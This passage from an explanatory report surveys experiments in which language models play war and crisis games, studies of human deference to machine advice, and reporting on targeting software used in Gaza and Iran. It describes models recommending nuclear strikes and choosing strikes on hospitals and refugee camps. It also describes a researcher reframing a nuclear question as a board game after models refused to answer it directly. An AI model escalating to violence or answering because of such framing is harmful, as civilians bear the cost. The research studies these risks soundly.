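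When asked the same escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, the figure was 42 per cent. An officer who got a nuclear threat from DeepSeek would often have got a milder recommendation by asking again. Gemini was by far the most consistent model, giving the same answer all five times on 72 per cent of questions, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

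A model that was cautious in a crisis wasn't necessarily cautious on other subjects either. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. All the models almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons.

### Why one experiment found 95 per cent and another under 2

Much of the gap comes from counting different things. Payne counted games with at least one nuclear strike, and his games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 28 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns.

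His data also allow a rough count of individual moves. Models made 28 moves at 450 or above before the last turn of a game, and at most 42 more on last turns, since there were 21 games with two sides each. At least 32 of the 42 sides reached that level at some point. The total was therefore between 32 and 70 of about 650 moves, or roughly 5 to 11 per cent, and some of those were threats. That share is still well above Jensen's figure for nuclear use, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 95 and 2 per cent.

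Several differences in design could explain the rest. Payne's models faced opponents who escalated too, and once one side had used a nuclear weapon, the other had to decide how to answer. Jensen's models dealt with a fixed situation in which nobody reacted. Payne also offered a limited strike on a military target among many intermediate steps, whereas Jensen offered only "use of nuclear force", which may sound like a bigger decision. There is some evidence against this last explanation, because models in the benchmark responded in much the same way whether the added sentences mentioned a tactical or a strategic strike.

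The goal in the prompt probably matters more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single decision in the last round of a contest between two imaginary countries, Alpha and Beta. Each model advised Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy Beta and win the game at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as an academic board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

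GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, and DeepSeek V3.2 in two.

| | Task | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Games of up to 40 turns, won by gaining territory | Reached 450 or above in 64% of games | Not tested |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation to a real country | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move in a game that a launch is sure to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs | Launched in 83–100% of runs |

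Touchent's task involved one answer and no live opponent, so a very high rate of nuclear use doesn't require a long game or an escalating enemy. Presenting the decision as a game, rewarding winning and not counting deaths seems to be enough. As in the simple attack rule, leaving out the losses makes a strike look worthwhile. The scenario also gave no reason to fear a nuclear first strike, because Beta couldn't launch one.

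We can't infer from these results how newer models would behave. The three experiments tested models as recent as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4. An older version's record is a poor guide, since GPT-5.2 alone ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them, depending on the task.

### Prompts, settings and languages

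If a task can make a model more violent, its users may also be able to make it less violent. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rerunning the neutral version of Rivera's war simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and added short instructions to the prompt.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 per cent, and asking it to write down ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 per cent. No nuclear attacks occurred with that last instruction, though they were already rare without it, at roughly six attacks in every ten runs, or about one action in 400. Conflicts still escalated less sharply over the 14 days under every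 setting.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless use exaggerates the danger, at least for one small model. But they measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims, so they can't tell a wise policy from a merely passive one. The safeguard is also an instruction of fewer than fifty words, which an impatient officer could easily delete or replace with one that pushed the model toward escalation.

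Touchent's experiment shows how unpredictable the effects of such instructions can be. In one version Alpha was already winning by a wide margin and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. To find out why, Touchent kept the same situation and told the model to write all its analysis in either English or Japanese, whatever the language of the prompt.

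| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in mattered much more than the language of the question. When it reasoned in Japanese, the model often mentioned that a strike would kill people, which the prompt had not. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, contains more about victims than English writing does, though nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. When Claude used moral words in its English reasoning, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the moral words caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasons and its decision together.

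The instruction to reason in English raised the share of English runs that ended in a launch from 40 to 93 per cent. Elbaum and Panter had found that written reflection made their model less likely to escalate, but they had told it to reflect on risk. Simply telling a model to reason more may just make it better at pursuing the goal in its prompt.

Using Japanese reduced launches by the three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Using French or Portuguese raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 100 per cent when Alpha was already winning. A country that tested a model only in English could get quite different advice when its officers used it in their own language.

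### Strikes on civilian targets

Escalation scores don't show whether an attack is lawful. A conventional strike on a refugee camp scores lower than a nuclear threat, but it plainly violates the duty of distinction. Drinkall therefore adapted Rivera's design to count strikes by type of target. In each simulation, one model played all six unnamed countries in an air war lasting 14 turns, and each country could take three actions per turn. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses (such as bridges and power stations), and five on civilian targets, including a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

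| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average civilian targets struck per run | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average dual-use targets struck per run | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

A run could contain up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 per cent of them. The law does not excuse such attacks because they are rare. The failures are also worrying because the task was easy. Real targeting officers have to work out whether a building is a hospital, but the models Drinkall tested chose strikes that had the word "hospital" in their names.

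To compare how much harm the models would accept, Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 221 for an urban residential area. The average for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so short tests could miss the worst behaviour. The figures are useful for comparing models but can't predict deaths, since casualties depend on such things as the time of day and whether the attacker gave a warning.

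Drinkall warns that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged the models to choose them. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better in the same game.

### What the games are evidence of

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to calling such experiments wargames. Militaries run wargames to find out how people judge, argue and make mistakes under pressure, and the discussion afterwards is often more useful than the result. A game played only by language models produces data about language models, so Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat it as a study of nuclear crises between people. They would rather use models to help write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond to human players and sort through the notes afterwards.

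Payne already agreed with part of this objection in his paper, which appeared two months before their article. He presents the games largely as a study of "machine psychology" and says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. But he also wants to use models to explore human crises once researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning, and he draws conclusions about theories of war between states. For example, he reports that opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, and takes this as evidence that nuclear threats rarely deter. The objection is strong here because he had no human players to calibrate against and his scoring took territory away from whichever side backed down.

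This objection is much weaker against using the games to test the models themselves. If a staff officer will ask a model for courses of action, the model's tendencies matter even if they are nothing like a human's. Panda and Reddie accept that the experiments can reveal those tendencies, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how far the results apply beyond the models.

Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. Most published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less is about how to end a war or live with defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. They keep their doubts for private meetings, and no model has been trained on records of those. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a more warlike version of strategy than leaders follow.

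The other experiments give this explanation some support. Touchent's results fit the idea that models pick up attitudes from what people have written, and in Rivera's experiment the model with the least corrective training escalated most. But the public record can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 gave in to one opponent after another until Payne set it a deadline. Payne guesses that RLHF made the model reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure could overcome this reluctance. Panda and Reddie attribute almost the opposite hypothesis to him, that RLHF makes models keen to escalate.

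They propose that strategists write more about restraint and ending wars, partly so that future models will learn from it. Elbaum and Panter tested a related idea on a small scale by adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the prompt. This lowered the average escalation score by only 8 per cent, far less than a direct request to think about de-escalation did. Training a model on a large body of such writing might have a larger effect, but changing the prompt can't test that.

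Payne responds to the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave like cold warriors. Each model played both countries, and the differences between the models persisted whichever side they played. The setting therefore didn't determine everything, but measuring how much it raised the level of violence across all the models would require a version of the game with different rules and less alarming texts.

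Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But no real crisis has ended on a fixed date with the whole prize going to whoever was ahead. Payne also suggests that the human taboo may look stronger than it is, because we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use. To find out how unusual the models are, researchers need to give experts the same scenarios, as Lamparth's team did in 2024 and as Jensen and colleagues recommend for their own benchmark. Even that comparison would measure only what a model advises, not whether an officer would accept a bad recommendation, which is when the damage occurs.

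## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

A human approver is a safeguard only if they sometimes reject what the machine recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, makes rejection less likely. Accident reports can show that a crew trusted a wrong reading, but not what the same people would have decided without it. Experimenters can find this out by recording a person's judgement, giving them a machine's advice and asking again.

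### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how a robot's advice affects decisions about whether to kill, first with 135 students and then with 423 American adults online. Participants were first shown pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick over places that held enemies and a tilde over places that held civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its assessment, participants answered again, and finally they chose whether to fire a missile.

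The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. In fact it could not analyse the photographs at all, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the rounds whether or not the participant was right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
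| Final decisions to fire or hold that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

When the robot disagreed, the online adults were less accurate than chance. But people almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much as it did when the robot disagreed, roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online adults.

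The robot's appearance made little difference. Students changed their answers about as often for a projected image as for a life-sized machine. Online, people reversed their answers 68 per cent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65 per cent for a plain device that showed its answer in a text box. Participants' confidence in their own answers mattered more. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. Participants were also more willing to change an answer of "enemy" than one of "civilian", so the robot's advice was more likely to dissuade them from a strike than to persuade them to order one.

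### When deferring is a mistake

If both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should defer to a partner who is right 90 per cent of the time. The participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could judge the robot only by what it said and how often it disagreed with them. A robot with 90 per cent accuracy, making its mistakes independently, would disagree with such a person in about a third of rounds. By chance, it would disagree in six or more of the 12 rounds about one time in six. Six disagreements were therefore only weak evidence that something was wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people will trust a machine without proof that it works, but weaker evidence about whether they would keep trusting one they had seen fail.

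The harm from deferring to a machine also depends on what is at stake. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 attacks, 100 of them on the wrong target. A reviewer whose own judgement is right 72 per cent of the time would object to 72 of the wrong attacks and 252 of the 900 correct ones.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stands by every objection | 72 | 252 |
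| Gives way 58% of the time, as the students did | 30 | 106 |
| Always gives way | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer should stand by every objection if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good. If the two matter equally, the reviewer should always defer to the program, which makes having a reviewer pointless. The better choice changes at a ratio of 3.5. So whether the students' behaviour would count as bias in such a job depends on the weight given to civilian lives as well as on the program's accuracy.

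### Knowing a little about AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback and then ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer each. Advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

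The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners in many fields overestimate how much they understand. The results fit this expectation. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. The last estimate is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

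Much of the advice was right, so switching was not necessarily automation bias. Participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would have produced 2.5. A person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

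The aircraft task also partly tests the cross-check that helped American officers dismiss the false missile warnings of 1980. Switching rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in the harder rounds, which gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft. Because both conditions changed together, the experiment can't show which one made people rely more on the advice.

### West Point cadets

In 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex,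 practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets' odds of following bad advice were about 60 per cent lower, a large difference, although they made only 20 such mistakes in all. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, but the difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers allowed for this. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI changed rapidly in that time. The cadets were students, aged about 23 on average, who had yet to take up their first posts as officers.

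The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser's description mentioned extensive testing, while the comparable civilians hardly responded to it. Trusting a well-tested adviser more seems sensible, but the cadets would probably also rely more on a bad system if their superiors told them it had passed its tests.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of all easier rounds with AI advice, and call this algorithm aversion. The count appears to include people who kept an answer that the advice had confirmed, so it isn't good evidence that cadets ignore machines when they shouldn't.

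### Is it the machine?

The cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. A longer study suggests the same. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and had to choose a point on a five-point scale from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

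The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing all the civilians. About half the cadets changed their answer, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer.

No control group answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. The dilemma also had no factually correct answer that advice could lead them away from. Still, the robot and the human had much the same influence, which suggests that part of what people call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice. Replacing the software with a human analyst wouldn't remove that readiness. The practical difference is scale, because one faulty program can give the same bad advice to every reviewer in an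 army.

### Advice that is nearly always right

In the drone and aircraft experiments, the advice was deliberately unreliable. An armed force would presumably not keep a targeting program that was wrong half the time, so officers would see errors much less often. That could make them worse at catching the remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

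Suppose reviewers stop half the mistakes of a program that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only a tenth of the mistakes of one that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Wrong strikes would fall from 5 per cent of recommendations with the first program to 1.8 per cent with the second. The second program is safer because it makes fewer mistakes, and its reviewers prevent wrong strikes in only 0.2 per cent of recommendations.

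Simulated stakes are harder to correct for. Participants said they took the drone task seriously, but nobody could die and they weren't under fire. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that people under stress would trust a machine even more. A real officer might also check more carefully, knowing that a mistake would kill someone. The researchers acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to military procedure, so its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts of how often officers will defer to a machine.

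### What might help

One common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The drone and aircraft experiments all did this, and people still changed correct answers to wrong ones, so it doesn't prevent deference. It may reduce deference, but the experiments can't show whether it does because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

Another proposal is to give officers more time. In the drone experiments, participants could take as long as they liked over the final photograph, but the symbol was no longer visible, so they could check only their memory. Extra time is more likely to help an officer who can use it to call up a second sensor or a recent image.

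Warnings about uncertainty have had mixed results. Most people followed the robot despite its warning that it was fallible, and the label "still undergoing testing" affected cadets much more than civilians. Displaying how uncertain the system is about a particular target differs somewhat from both warnings, because it would show a reviewer where to look more closely.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate for a time before the machine's advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They tested neither measure, and their evidence comes from an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which interventions of this kind reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. There is a decent case for trying them in targeting, because a reviewer who has to request the advice at least begins without it.

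### Threats without an approver

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automating a nuclear threat could make it more credible, an idea Johnson also raised. It described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack.

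In a survey of 800 members of the British public, respondents estimated the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin was in control. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the threat Putin controlled. A second survey of about 1,060 people left out the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

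The researchers then asked 117 British members of parliament, who put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, with no significant difference. But the MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The study didn't test either explanation.

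MPs are closer to power than the public, but few will ever advise on a nuclear crisis, and these MPs answered a survey without secret briefings or allies to consult. The scenario also put them on the side being threatened, so their answers are some evidence of whether the threat might work, but not of whether a leader would dare to make it. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of that. Even the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was only partly automated and left the final launch to an officer in a bunker.

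The public also thought the automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, by 13 percentage points in the first survey. The MPs saw no significant difference. A reputation for accidents may even help a government frighten its opponent, which gives it a bad reason to tolerate accidents.

### Whom people blame

Tossell and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction, a difference that shrank when the robot seemed more human. If the pattern carries over to weapons, observers would blame a machine that killed civilians less than a person who did the same. But those experiments concerned moral dilemmas in general, and they compared a robot with a human in the same role, so they don't show how people would divide blame between the officer who approved a strike, the commander who set the rules and the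 company that built the software.

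## Field evidence: software that recommends targets in Gaza and Iran

The best evidence of how officers approve strikes in war comes from Gaza, where Israeli officers described their work to journalists, and from Iran, where an American strike destroyed a school on the first day of a war. Nobody has run an experiment on officers approving real strikes, and armed forces keep their targeting records secret.

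### What the Gospel and Lavender produce

The Gospel mainly recommends buildings and equipment for Israel's air force to bomb, while Lavender lists people. Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, developed the Gospel. The program's main user is a targeting directorate that the army set up in 2019 because the air force had run out of targets in Gaza. The Gospel searches surveillance data for things that resemble known enemy property and sends the matches to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. A match may be a rocket launcher, a command post or the home of a suspected fighter. The army has not disclosed exactly what data the program uses.

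Aviv Kohavi, who led the army until 2023, said the directorate produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, half of which Israel attacked, whereas it had previously produced 50 per year. The directorate's hundreds of staff or other tools probably account for much of that increase, though people often quote it as a measure of the software. At Kohavi's rate, Israel would have attacked about 550 of the directorate's targets during the 11-day war, but only about 200 of the 1,500 targets it struck came from the Gospel. An academic gave NPR a more modest estimate, that 20 intelligence officers might find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days and the Gospel 200 in 10 to 12 days. That would still make the program at least 50 times as fast as the officers.

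The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which studied the 2021 war, found that the Gospel's data was flawed because the army had thrown away its records of things analysts had examined and decided weren't targets. For example, if analysts had found that unusual aerials on a block of flats belonged to a radio hobbyist, the program couldn't learn from that discarded record that such aerials may be harmless, and could recommend a similar building next time. The institute's vice-president hoped that the army had since fixed the problem.

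The main public account of Lavender is *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He reported that the program analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. How it weighs the evidence is not public. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 lists features that such a system could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones or addresses often. If Lavender relied on address changes, the war would have made them much less useful as evidence, because most civilians in Gaza had to move too.

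### Twenty seconds a name

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender had at one point listed about 37,000 men as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved the list for general use.

The 10 per cent error rate applies to the people on the list, not to all the civilians whom the program examined. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were not militants. With a sample of 300 names, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points, which puts the number wrongly listed between 2,400 and 5,000.

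The larger uncertainty is what the checkers counted as correct. One officer told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such data may be much better at finding people who work for Hamas than at finding people whom soldiers may lawfully attack. People could also change the score threshold for the list, so the sample's result may not hold for a longer list.

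One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He told Abraham that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the account, the main check before a strike on a junior suspect was whether the target was a man, because Hamas's armed wing has no women in its ranks. This check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a civil defence worker whose phone calls resembled a militant's, or a man with the same name as a militant.

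At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks. Spending an hour on each would take about 18 years of full-time work. The army could have assigned more people or approved fewer targets, but the officers described pressure to find more. One defended the trade-off, saying it wasn't worth spending much time and manpower on a junior militant and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error".

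Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Officers often attacked junior suspects at home with unguided bombs, which can destroy a whole house, because they did not want to use expensive guided bombs on unimportant people. A program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a suspect went home. Sometimes the suspect left again before the bomb fell, and it killed only his family or neighbours.

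A fixed allowance like this has the same fault as the American casualty cut-off if officers treat it as permission. Misidentification makes the fault worse, because if the man on the list is not a militant, a strike within the limit may kill 15 other civilians for no military advantage.

### The army's denial and later reporting

The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It told The Guardian, which had received the officers' testimony from Abraham's team, that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

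Both accounts describe a database that combines intelligence on suspected militants, and in both a person makes the decision. They differ on whether the software scored and listed people, and on whether the independent examination took place. Even if a directive requires that examination, officers under pressure can reduce it to 20 seconds. However, six unnamed officers are the only public source for the size of the list, its error rate and the time they spent on each name, and the army has not published figures that would let anyone check their claims.

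Later reporting supported the account of civilian deaths but put more emphasis on the army's rules for strikes. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets, and that commanders had approved a few strikes that endangered more than 100. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had followed the law. Commanders set these limits, which applied to more than the names on Lavender's list, so better software would not have changed them.

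In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on internal documents about another system, Server in the Sky, which runs on computers inside Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets using the drone's cameras and sensors, and decides whether to send the information to command centres, aircrew or ground troops. Haaretz reported that the army used the drones extensively in Gaza and later over Iran. Unlike the Lavender account, this report is based on documents, but it covers what the system can do more than how carefully anyone checked its results.

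### Maven and the first day in Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

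The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video automatically. The software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. Commanders see the results on one map. They can select a target, and the software suggests which unit should attack it and with what weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system replaced eight or nine separate ones.

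Before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system, but sources disagree about what it did. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day to Claude. American forces hit about that many targets, many of which were probably on lists that analysts had compiled over decades. Anthropic, which was suing the administration in a dispute over limits on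 Claude's military use, declined to comment to the Post.

Maven organises records and, separately, recognises objects in images. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in poor conditions, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It also describes an experimental Air Force program that was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. But there is no evidence that image recognition caused the most notorious mistake of the war, which began with an old record.

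### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood in Minab, a town in southern Iran, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the school building and the base in the same compound in 2013. By early 2016 a wall separated them and the school had its own entrances. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

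All of that can be established without secret information, but the account of what American intelligence did with it comes largely from unnamed officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, which draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. They said an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff used the database, so they did not see the note.

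The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand, according to The Decoder. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Each site has an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. For Minab, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Officials reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its classification as an IRGC facility.

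The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had been standing for at least three years and the play area for about two. If the date is right, the imagery's age can't fully explain the mistake, because reviewers either missed signs of a school visible in their own images or trusted the label more than the picture.

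In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. The IRGC's naval division was high on the target list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing and assessing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

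Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Nothing in their account indicates that Maven was designed to do this at the time, so staff may have been reassured by the absence of a warning when the software had not checked the intelligence.

CNN's sources gave a different account in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They said that databases did contain warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts can be true if the warnings covered many old entries and staff were relying on Maven to identify the particular ones that were wrong. But the fault in CNN's account lies with commanders who bypassed a warning, rather than with people who trusted a safeguard that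 wasn't there, as in Bloomberg's.

People still had to review the targets Maven recommended, a process that normally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, confidence that the Minab site was military remained high throughout. An optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

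Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site either. These reviews were not required but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams by about 90 per cent, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten to one. The officials said the military had also decided not to involve the team in planning. They could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

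Restoring the old team would probably not have been enough by itself. If a review took an hour, one person would need 25 working weeks to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need two and a half. A team of ten might still have caught the mistake by starting with buildings on the edges of bases or those with old records, but it could not have checked all 1,000 targets in a few days.

### The missiles and the death toll

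Missiles hit the school about an hour or two into the war, as teachers were sending the children home and phoning their parents. Many families had received less than half an hour's notice that the school was closing. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, although some witnesses and Iranian officials described three strikes. Abdollah Karyanipak was waiting outside for his two sons, who both died. He told the Washington Post that the first blast threw him through the air and that more explosions followed within seconds.

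Early death tolls were higher than later ones. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities for a toll of at least 175, while Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the authorities' figure as 168. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, compiled its own list from dozens of sources. It also records an April statement by Minab's prosecutor that revised the toll to 156.

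| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch | At least 175 | Not given separately |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Amnesty International | 168 | At least 110 |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
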